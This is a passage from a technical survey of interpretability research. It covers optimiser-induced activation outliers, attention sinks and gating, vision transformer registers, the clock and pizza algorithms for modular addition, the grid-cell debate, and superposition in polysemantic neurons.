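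Milder changes support the same conclusion. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grows less when Adam's divisor includes a larger constant, which makes the division less sensitive to each coordinate's past gradients. A lower learning rate also reduces this growth, although it applies equally to all coordinates. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), higher learning rates raised the ratio of the largest to the median activation for every optimiser tested. The learning rate probably amplifies outliers without determining which coordinates they occupy.

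Adam may also affect more than the residual stream. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that Adam's running average of squared gradients is one reason word vectors are distributed unevenly across directions. A modified version of Adam reduced this unevenness.

### Training without outliers

Adam is still the dominant optimiser, but developers have begun to use Muon for large models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon. Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It factors the gradient as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of the different directions, and replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$, so that all directions get about the same strength. If we rotate the coordinates, $G$ becomes $QG$ and the update becomes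 $QUV^\top$, which is the old update rotated in the same way, so Muon has no preferred coordinates.

However, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* that switching to Muon was not enough to remove outliers from models with 1.4 billion parameters. After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 1,575.12 with Muon. That Muon run used Adam for the word embeddings, as is common, but a run with no Adam anywhere still had an excess kurtosis of 361.35. They also tested two changes to the model, a single-gain normalisation layer and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings. Adding only the normalisation layer to Muon gave 66.69, adding only the matrix gave 703.23, and adding both gave 0.04.

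The outlier-free model averaged 41.4 over ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model, so the outliers are not essential at this size. Park and colleagues then trained the outlier-free design on a trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. This is much stronger evidence than a 12-million-parameter model can provide, but they did not test larger models.

A successful remedy can also reveal little about the cause. *TWEO* cuts outliers from more than 10,000 to less than 20 by adding a term to the training loss, with no change to the architecture. This does not show that models have outliers because their loss lacks this term.

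The main lesson for interpretability is that reading single coordinates may be misleading. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are oversized whatever the input, and they suspect that these coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature. If they are right, a researcher trying to interpret the largest coordinate would be studying a by-product of training. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that sparse autoencoder features line up with the outlier coordinates. If that holds up, the optimiser affects the directions of features as well as the size of a few numbers. *Beyond Outliers* gives a reason not to read too much into low kurtosis. It compared six optimisers and found that kurtosis didn't predict how well models perform after compression, although engineers worry about outliers because of their effect on that performance.

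Directions can also be special for reasons unrelated to the optimiser. In an August 2026 post, Guda takes the unembedding vector of the token a model is about to predict and sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary across prompts. He calls this ordering privileged because it predicts the effect of disturbing the model. In ten instruction-tuned models, scrambling the most variable group of directions at every step changed the first generated token for 64 per cent of prompts. Scrambling the next group usually left several tokens intact, and scrambling a random group took effect much later.

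This doesn't conflict with the Adam results, because the unembedding vectors rotate along with the stream, so Guda's ordering would survive a rotation that destroyed the outlier coordinates. But scrambling the directions that vary most is bound to move the activation further than scrambling random ones, which may account for part of the difference. Guda notes that his random control is imperfect and that he tested only one depth. He also didn't retrain any models, so his results can't show which design choice, if any, produces the ordering.

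### Attention on the first token

In many language models, attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, even when it is only a marker for the start. Researchers call this an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52 per cent of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. The same token often carries massive activations, which are a few extremely large values in its residual stream. These activations differ from the outliers above, which appear at all positions.

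The explanation starts with softmax, the function that turns a head's comparison scores $s_{ij}$ into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head finds the opening bracket that matches a closing one, and the text has no brackets. Spreading its weight evenly would add a blend of irrelevant words to the residual stream, but the head can add almost nothing by putting the weight on a token from which it copies almost nothing. The first token suits this purpose because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

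An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each word, but not how much information the head copies from it. A head that is in effect switched off can give most of its weight to the first word while copying almost nothing from it. Someone who reads the map as a record of what the model consulted would wrongly conclude that the first word matters a great deal.

Kaul and colleagues tested this account by retraining GPT-2 with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax. With three tokens that each score −4, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of one third, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.017. The first token's share of all attention fell from 46 to 4 per cent, with no loss of performance. In another run they kept ordinary softmax but let the first ten tokens attend to one another. One token still dominated, but it was the fifth instead of the first. Softmax therefore creates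 the need for a sink, whose position depends on which tokens can attend to which.

Kaul and colleagues also tested softmax-1 and OrthoAdam separately and together, which distinguishes the two kinds of large activation. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 with neither change, kurtosis was 514.9 for the first token and 141.5 for the others. Softmax-1 alone lowered the first-token figure to 175.4 and left the other about the same. OrthoAdam alone lowered the first-token figure only to 446.4 but the other to 20.2. Together they lowered the figures to 10.1 and 7.3. Kaul and colleagues call the two phenomena unrelated, but these results suggest an overlap at the first token, where it took both changes to remove the outliers.

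### Letting a head switch itself off

A gate is another way to let a head do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each head by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. If $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ the normalised residual stream and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

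where $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They compared over 30 variants, mostly of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. The gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent.

Adding a gate changes several things at once. It adds parameters, makes the attention block less linear and steadies training, and the gated model also predicts text better. The variants help to separate these effects:

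| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head, computed from the current token | 4.8% | 94 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Applied to each earlier token's value vector | 29.7% | 125 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Separate for each head, but never below one half | 45.1% | 892 |

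The gate in the last row has the same parameters and is also non-linear, but it can't close, and the sink came back almost completely. This is good evidence that sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) similarly found that sinks survived when the gate depended only on a token's position or its initial embedding.

The table also shows that massive activations can mostly disappear while much of the sink remains, as with the gate on value vectors. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model showed this even more clearly, with strong sinks and no massive activations. An earlier theory held that heads produce massive activations by driving the scores of all other tokens far below zero. Sinks don't require such low scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and −5, for example, give the same weights as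 0 and −10. The outlier-free model produced its sinks with more balanced scores.

It is less clear how gates remove massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), which found similar reductions in Pythia-410M and a Qwen model with a billion parameters, proposes an explanation based on training. When many later positions attend to one token, their gradients flow back through it, and this concentration of gradients may build up the massive activations. A gate weakens each of those gradients. If this explanation is right, adding a gate to a trained model might not have the same effect as training with one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence from Qiu and colleagues stops at 15 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, and that newly deployed models differ from theirs in both architecture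 and context length.

Attention maps from gated models no longer show a large sink, but they can still be misleading. A head can attend strongly to a relevant word and then close its gate, so that almost nothing reaches the residual stream. Researchers have to look at the gate values as well as the attention maps.

### Bright patches in image models

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. They add an extra token, called CLS, that summarises the whole image. In many models, a map of where the CLS token attends highlights a few patches of empty background, although it should roughly outline the main object.

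In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced this to tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the rest. These outliers made up 2.37 per cent of tokens in the largest version of Meta's DINOv2. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours. Linear probes could recover a patch's position from 41.7 per cent of normal tokens but only 22.8 per cent of outliers. Yet a single outlier token was much better for classifying the whole image, with 79.1 per cent accuracy on aircraft types compared with 17.1 per cent for a normal token. The researchers concluded that the model overwrites patches it can spare with information about the whole image.

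They tested this by retraining three kinds of model with a few extra blank tokens, called registers. The long vectors disappeared from the image patches, and one register was enough to make the attention maps visibly cleaner. A method that finds objects without labels located them correctly in 55.4 per cent of cases on a standard test when it used DINOv2 with registers, up from 35.3 per cent without them. Image classification improved slightly. But with OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, object discovery got slightly worse even though the maps were cleaner.

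Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got much the same result without retraining. In OpenCLIP, they found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer caused the long vectors. They added one blank token, copied each neuron's highest activation to it and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vectors moved to the new token and the attention maps became clean. With the same method, object discovery on a released DINOv2 model rose from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent of a version trained with registers. Changing random neurons had little effect.

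Setting those neurons to zero everywhere, without adding a token to hold their values, lowered OpenCLIP's classification accuracy by about 20 per cent. The model needs the stored values, but they can be held outside the image. Jiang and colleagues point out that the DINOv2 models with and without registers come from separate training runs, so small differences between them may be due to chance. Their edit avoids this problem because the same model can be compared before and after the change.

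These neurons would be easy to misread. They respond to no particular image content, so feature visualisation would miss what they do.

In a later replication, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed several of Darcet and colleagues' findings. Darcet and colleagues had tied unusually long vectors mainly to large models, but the replication also found them in some small ones. In a smaller DINOv2, the attention maps had bright patches without unusually long vectors, so a bright patch doesn't prove that the model is using it for storage.

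Retraining with registers shows that a lack of spare tokens contributes to outlier patches, but not why some models never develop them. DINOv2 has these patches and the original DINO doesn't, and the two models differ in their data and training objective. DINOv2 is also trained to predict hidden patches, but this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenCLIP isn't and still has the outliers. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which part of training is responsible. Finding out would require adding the differences to the original DINO one at a time.

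## Does the design decide which algorithm a network appears to learn?

Outliers and attention sinks are mostly side effects of a model's design. The design might also affect which algorithm a network uses for its task. If so, a researcher who works out one network's algorithm can't assume that a slightly different network uses it too. Researchers have argued about this for small networks that do arithmetic and for networks that keep track of an animal's position.

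### The clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but took about 10,000 passes through them to become accurate on the rest. This delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking. The researchers then worked out from the weights and activations how the network found its answers.

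The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. It then adds the two angles, using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Finally, it gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

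On a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the next-best answer scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on the others.

This procedure is now called the clock algorithm, and the evidence for it was strong. A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. Nanda and colleagues got broadly consistent results with different depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on their work to investigate whether networks learn the same kind of algorithm for other mathematical groups.

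The clock algorithm has to multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Attention makes this easy, because a weight that depends on one token can multiply a vector from another. A network without learned attention might have to do something else.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested this with networks that add modulo 59. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

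$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is one. At $\alpha = 1$ the network has ordinary attention. At $\alpha = 0$ it gives every position the same weight, so the attention block can only add the two numbers' vectors together.

The network with $\alpha = 0$ still put the numbers on circles, but it seemed to take the average of the two points instead of adding their angles. The coordinates of that average are

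$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

Both coordinates contain the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$, and the remaining factors are the coordinates of a point on the unit circle. The average therefore has length $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ and lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum.

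On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 2 are at 30 and 60 degrees. Their average has length 0.97 and points to 45 degrees, half the angle of their sum, 3. On the clock, 10 and 5 also add up to 3, but their average has length 0.26 and points the opposite way, to 225 degrees. The averages for each answer therefore fall in two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm.

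To treat opposite slices alike, the network needs absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute. Since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, subtracting absolute values also doubles the angle. The final score is approximately

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by the length of the average. It fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, the average of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent when the researchers kept only one circle, and 91.4 per cent with three circles.

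Zhong and colleagues used two metrics to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. In the pizza algorithm, the network adds the vectors first, so the same change to either has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the gradients for the two vectors was 99.37 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33.36 per cent in the ordinary one.

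The other metric, distance irrelevance, uses the score $L$ that the network gives to the correct answer. It divides the average spread of this score among pairs with the same difference $d$ by its spread over all pairs:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \mathrm{std}(L \mid b-a=d)}{\mathrm{std}(L)}$$

The pizza algorithm's score depends heavily on the difference between the two inputs, so $q$ is low. $q$ was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

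As $\alpha$ rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher $\alpha$. This is good evidence that the amount of attention affects how the network's outputs behave, because the researchers varied it while holding width fixed. But the comparison covers only networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34.31 per cent of the one-layer runs and at most about 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' algorithms for later work.

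### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of implementing the same abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A network that adds modulo 91 could find the sum's remainders for 7 and 13 separately, then pick the number that fits both.

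A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, but arranging the numbers on a circle can serve a similar purpose. On the circle with frequency 20, numbers that differ by 3 are neighbours, because 3 × 20 is one more than 59. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 3, 6 and 56, somewhat like a detector for multiples of 3. Neurons with several frequencies can together identify the answer, although any one of them leaves many candidates.

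McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs. In all of them, the input to most first-layer neurons was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact.

This algorithm is abstract but testable, because it implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks followed this pattern. When the modulus was 66, they also favoured frequencies that share a factor with it, which allow exact remainders. Within this account, the design still affected how many frequencies a network used. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus. Adding an embedding or another layer cut this to a few, for reasons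 McCracken and colleagues don't know.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock and pizza networks represent their inputs in the same way. For any one frequency, the inputs to the MLP's neurons would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, and would fill a disc if it had only added the vectors. They downloaded one trained clock network and one trained pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and found a disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. The clock network's neurons were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of a pizza network. They conclude that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it "does not occur naturally in practice".

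They also proved that a circle can't arise if every neuron adds two such waves and the waves' offsets have the same distribution for $a$ as for $b$. The result is a disc if the two offsets are always equal, and otherwise a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They found the torus in MLPs that receive the two vectors side by side instead of added. So the design can change the geometry, although switching from constant to learned attention didn't.

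The two sides partly describe different levels. McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level circuits may differ, and compare them to two programs that run the same search algorithm with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the representations entering the MLP do not differ, which counts against the claim that attention does the clock's multiplication. But Zhong and colleagues' metrics concern the network's outputs and gradients. Two networks can start from the same disc and still produce outputs that depend differently on $a-b$, so the shared disc doesn't explain why one network scored 0.17 and the other 0.85.

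The most useful level depends on what a researcher wants to predict. From the abstract algorithm, a researcher can predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but not which sums it will get wrong when only one circle is left. In that case, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

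Researchers still use the output-level distinction. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with several learning rules. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and every rule, so by this measure all the networks count as clocks. In the same paper, the clock's waves explained 81 per cent of the variance in artificial data generated from the pizza formula, so a fairly good fit between one algorithm's formula and a network's outputs doesn't rule out the other algorithm.

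### Grid cells

Researchers studying grid cells drew conclusions about the brain from what trained networks learned. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that each fire when an animal is at any point in a hexagonal lattice of locations. They probably support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that similar units had emerged spontaneously in a network trained on this task. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues report that recurrent networks, which update the same set of units at every time step, develop hexagonal grid cells if they learn path integration and their activity can't be negative. If path integration reliably produced grid cells, that would help to explain why animals have them.

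Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to check this. Each network received a starting position and a sequence of velocities in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, and was trained to output its position. The researchers varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser, random seed and several other settings, including how the network had to encode its position. They used a lenient test for grid cells, counting a network as having them if even one unit had a high enough grid score.

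Nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those had grid-like units, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). These shares depend on which settings were sampled. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, so a more neutral sample would probably have contained even fewer networks with grid-like units.

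The encoding of the output mattered most. No grid cells appeared when the network was trained to output its position as ordinary coordinates, or as a distance and an angle. They also didn't appear when the output was a set of artificial place cells, each responding around one location, if each cell's response was a simple bell-shaped bump. Grid cells did appear when each response was a narrow bump minus a wider one, but only for a particular version called a difference of softmaxes.

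*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) helps to explain this. A plain bump consists mostly of long waves across the room. Subtracting a wider bump removes the longest of them and leaves a band around one spatial frequency. Hidden units trained to reproduce such targets pick up waves of that frequency, and if their activity can't be negative, the waves tend to combine into a hexagonal pattern. In the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, the width of the bump set the spacing of the grid. Almost every network had only one spacing, while animals have several.

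Whether grid cells formed also depended on details of the target that were easy to miss. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers described the target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. Networks trained on the target as described didn't form grids. In a dense search of targets close to the one in the code, only one run out of 1,086 did better than the code's version, and two runs that differed from that run only in the random seed did poorly. When the researchers made the artificial place cells more realistic by giving them several response areas of different sizes, the networks still tracked their position but had no grid cells.

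Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agree with their theory, and that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the theory is about the targets, not path integration. They also disputed the theory's reliability, since many networks with suitable targets didn't form grids.

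Part of this disagreement came from the range of settings each side tested. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply showed that grid cells survive changes in the target's width, but it tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Their own tests covered 8 to 20 centimetres, and grid cells often disappeared. Because the reply used larger networks, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their tests with 4,096 units instead of 1,024 and got the same result. The other side had also released code in which plain bumps produced lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices were square and disappeared with less dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or a different optimiser.

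Dorrell and Whittington (2026), who have their own theory of grid cells, review the dispute in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* They think the brain could use finely tuned settings, so they don't consider the need for them a fatal objection. They consider the targets a more serious problem, because real place cells look more like plain bumps than like the difference of two bumps. They also give evidence that path integration matters. Without it, these targets produce two groups of hexagonal units rotated 30 degrees from each other, and adding it aligns the groups, as in animals. They conclude that path integration, a good code for position and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity robustly produce grid cells when combined, although nobody has established exactly which limits are necessary.

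The review also describes a finding that casts doubt on inferring a unit's function from its firing pattern. In standard recurrent networks trained on this task, units that respond in parallel bands seem to do the path integration, and the networks can do it without their grid cells. A network that reproduces the brain's pattern may therefore not use it for the same purpose.

### What each study varied

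Repeating an experiment with new random seeds can't reveal the effect of a choice that all the runs share. For example, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. Someone who trained many ordinary transformers would see the frequencies vary, but would be unlikely to discover that constant attention changes the outputs.

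| Study | Varied | Kept the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Seed, depth, width, prime modulus, amount of data | Learned attention |
| Zhong and colleagues | Amount of attention, width, depth | Modulus |
| McCracken and colleagues | Seed, width, depth, MLP or transformer, prime and composite moduli | Type of task |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Seed, attention, how the inputs are combined | Modulus |
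| Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) | Seed, architecture, activation function, optimiser, output encoding | Path integration in one room |

A claim about what networks in general learn is supported only across the range of networks tested. It also needs to specify a level of description, because networks can share an abstract algorithm and still differ in their outputs. Many explanations may fit even a single network, as the XOR circuits showed.

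It also matters whether researchers knew the answer in advance. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the grid-cell work, told the McGovern Institute that a network can provide useful predictions to test in the brain, but that reproducing a known result is less surprising because networks have so many parameters. In interpretability, too, predicting what a network with a changed design will learn before training it is a much harder test than finding a familiar algorithm in a network whose settings someone has already chosen.

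## Are neurons with several meanings a product of the architecture?

The networks that learned modular addition do one job, and researchers could match most of their neurons to simple waves. Networks trained on photographs or ordinary text are harder to interpret, partly because many of their neurons are polysemantic. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which neurons take on several meanings because the network has too few neurons. If that is right, any network of practical size will have polysemantic neurons. But if particular layers, activation functions or training penalties are the cause, developers could train networks without such neurons, and researchers would have less need for learned dictionaries.

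### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1, a network from 2014, sorts photographs into categories that include about a hundred kinds of dog. It is convolutional, meaning each neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying single neurons and reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that most of them were understandable.

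Their best examples were curve detectors in an early layer. They generated images that activated these neurons strongly, collected photographs that did the same, drew artificial curves at many angles, and traced how the weights combine smaller pieces into a curve. They also set all the weights by hand from their description and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Their explanation passed all of these tests, which makes it less likely to be wrong.

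Other neurons did not fit a single description. The cat-and-car neuron, number 55 in a layer called 4e, also responded to cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether it detected some subtle property shared by cats and cars, but rejected the idea because feature visualisation produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar cases from ResNet50, another image model. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

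Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't examine separately.

A circuit in the middle of InceptionV1 provided the evidence that mixing several meanings in one neuron could be useful to a network, rather than simply a failure to learn. One neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent car neuron. Instead, the car neuron feeds into several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. So the network had already separated cars from dogs and then apparently mixed them again. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers can still separate the two because cars and dogs rarely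 appear together. This was a bold conclusion to draw from one circuit, and Cammarata has since written that he never saw another example.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when a network would gain from such mixing. They trained very small networks on artificial data, where they knew what the features were. Each network receives a list $x$ of features, compresses it into a vector $h$ with fewer dimensions, and tries to reconstruct the list:

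$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature, and $b$ is a learned offset. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Suppose $W = [1, -1]$ and $b = 0$, so the network stores the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one.

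| Features | Stored number | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the reconstruction is perfect, because ReLU sets the other feature's negative output to zero. When both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the size of the smaller feature.

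Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often both occur. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose the two are independent and equally important. Errors occur only when both are active, and the squared errors then add up to 1/3 on average. Alternatively, the network could give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other. The expected errors are

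$$L_{\mathrm{share}} = \frac{p^2}{3}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{drop}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time ($p = 0.05$), sharing the dimension gives an error of about 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for dropping a feature. With these weights, sharing stops being better once $p$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in larger versions. With 20 features of varying importance and five dimensions, networks kept the five most important features when all 20 were often active. As the features became rarer, the networks first stored less important ones in opposite pairs, then arranged features more tightly. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, networks stored two features per dimension across a wide range of how often features were active. In other ranges, the features formed triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra.

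In the toy model, superposition depends on both the ReLU activation function and the rarity of the features. Without ReLU, the first row of the table would end at (0.8, −0.8), and the false signal would add as much error as ignoring the second feature. When Elhage and colleagues trained the same networks without ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, however rare the features were. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) followed this up by examining how sharing neurons between features can lower a network's loss.

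Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks. One obstacle is that the compressed vector $h$ has no activation function of its own, so we could rotate it freely, as we can the residual stream. Its coordinates therefore aren't neurons in the way an MLP's hidden units are. The basic model is also about storage, though the paper includes small networks that compute absolute values in superposition.

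This difference could matter a great deal. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained transformers with little spare capacity compress extra features into the residual stream in something like this way, but not into their MLP neurons. Her reasons are that superposition everywhere would create too much interference and that the residual stream needs the compression much more. She also cites a method that splits a network's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, the toy model could describe the residual stream well and still not explain why any MLP neuron seems to have several meanings.

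### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Two features can also end up on one neuron when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that some neurons in such networks still became polysemantic. A network's weights start at random values, so several features may by chance be most strongly linked to the same neuron at the start. A training penalty that encourages sparsity, or noise during training, can then keep them there.

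A rough calculation shows how easily features could start out sharing a neuron by chance. Suppose each of 100 features starts out closest to one of 1,000 neurons, picked at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will start together. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number is still about one half. The two-feature example suggests that training might leave such a pair together if the features have opposite signs and rarely occur together, because sharing then causes very little error.

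Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models, but their work doesn't show how many of a large network's mixed neurons it explains. Still, it means that we can't infer a shortage of neurons from the presence of a mixed neuron. The random starting weights and the training penalty are also possible causes, and a diagram of the architecture shows neither.

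To establish superposition, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires feature directions that are not perpendicular and a specified way to recover the features from the activations. Showing that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions also requires recovering more features than dimensions. A list of what a neuron responds to meets none of these requirements, so by this standard the cat-and-car neuron was evidence only of mixing, and superposition was a guess about the cause.

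Rotation is another possible explanation for neurons with several meanings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes these neurons to features that are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with individual neurons, a misalignment that activation functions only partly discourage. InceptionV1 discourages it more strongly than this suggests because its neurons use ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. Two vectors without negative entries can be perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. If cat faces and car fronts both activate neuron 55, their activation vectors can't be perpendicular, so a rotation alone doesn't explain that neuron.

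In language models, some apparent mixtures come from words with several meanings. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will activate for both lenders and riversides. A researcher who sorts its examples by topic would count it as polysemantic, although "the word bank" describes it well. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) separated the effect of the word from the effect of the meaning by comparing how much a model's activations overlap for the same word with different meanings and for different words with the same meaning. Sharing a word consistently produced more overlap than sharing a meaning, in models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. The same problem appeared in sparse autoencoders, where 18 to 36 per cent of features blended different senses of a word.

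### Designs meant to give cleaner neurons

If the activation function helps to determine whether features share neurons, a different one might keep them apart. This was the idea behind *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), which replaced the activation function in transformer MLPs with

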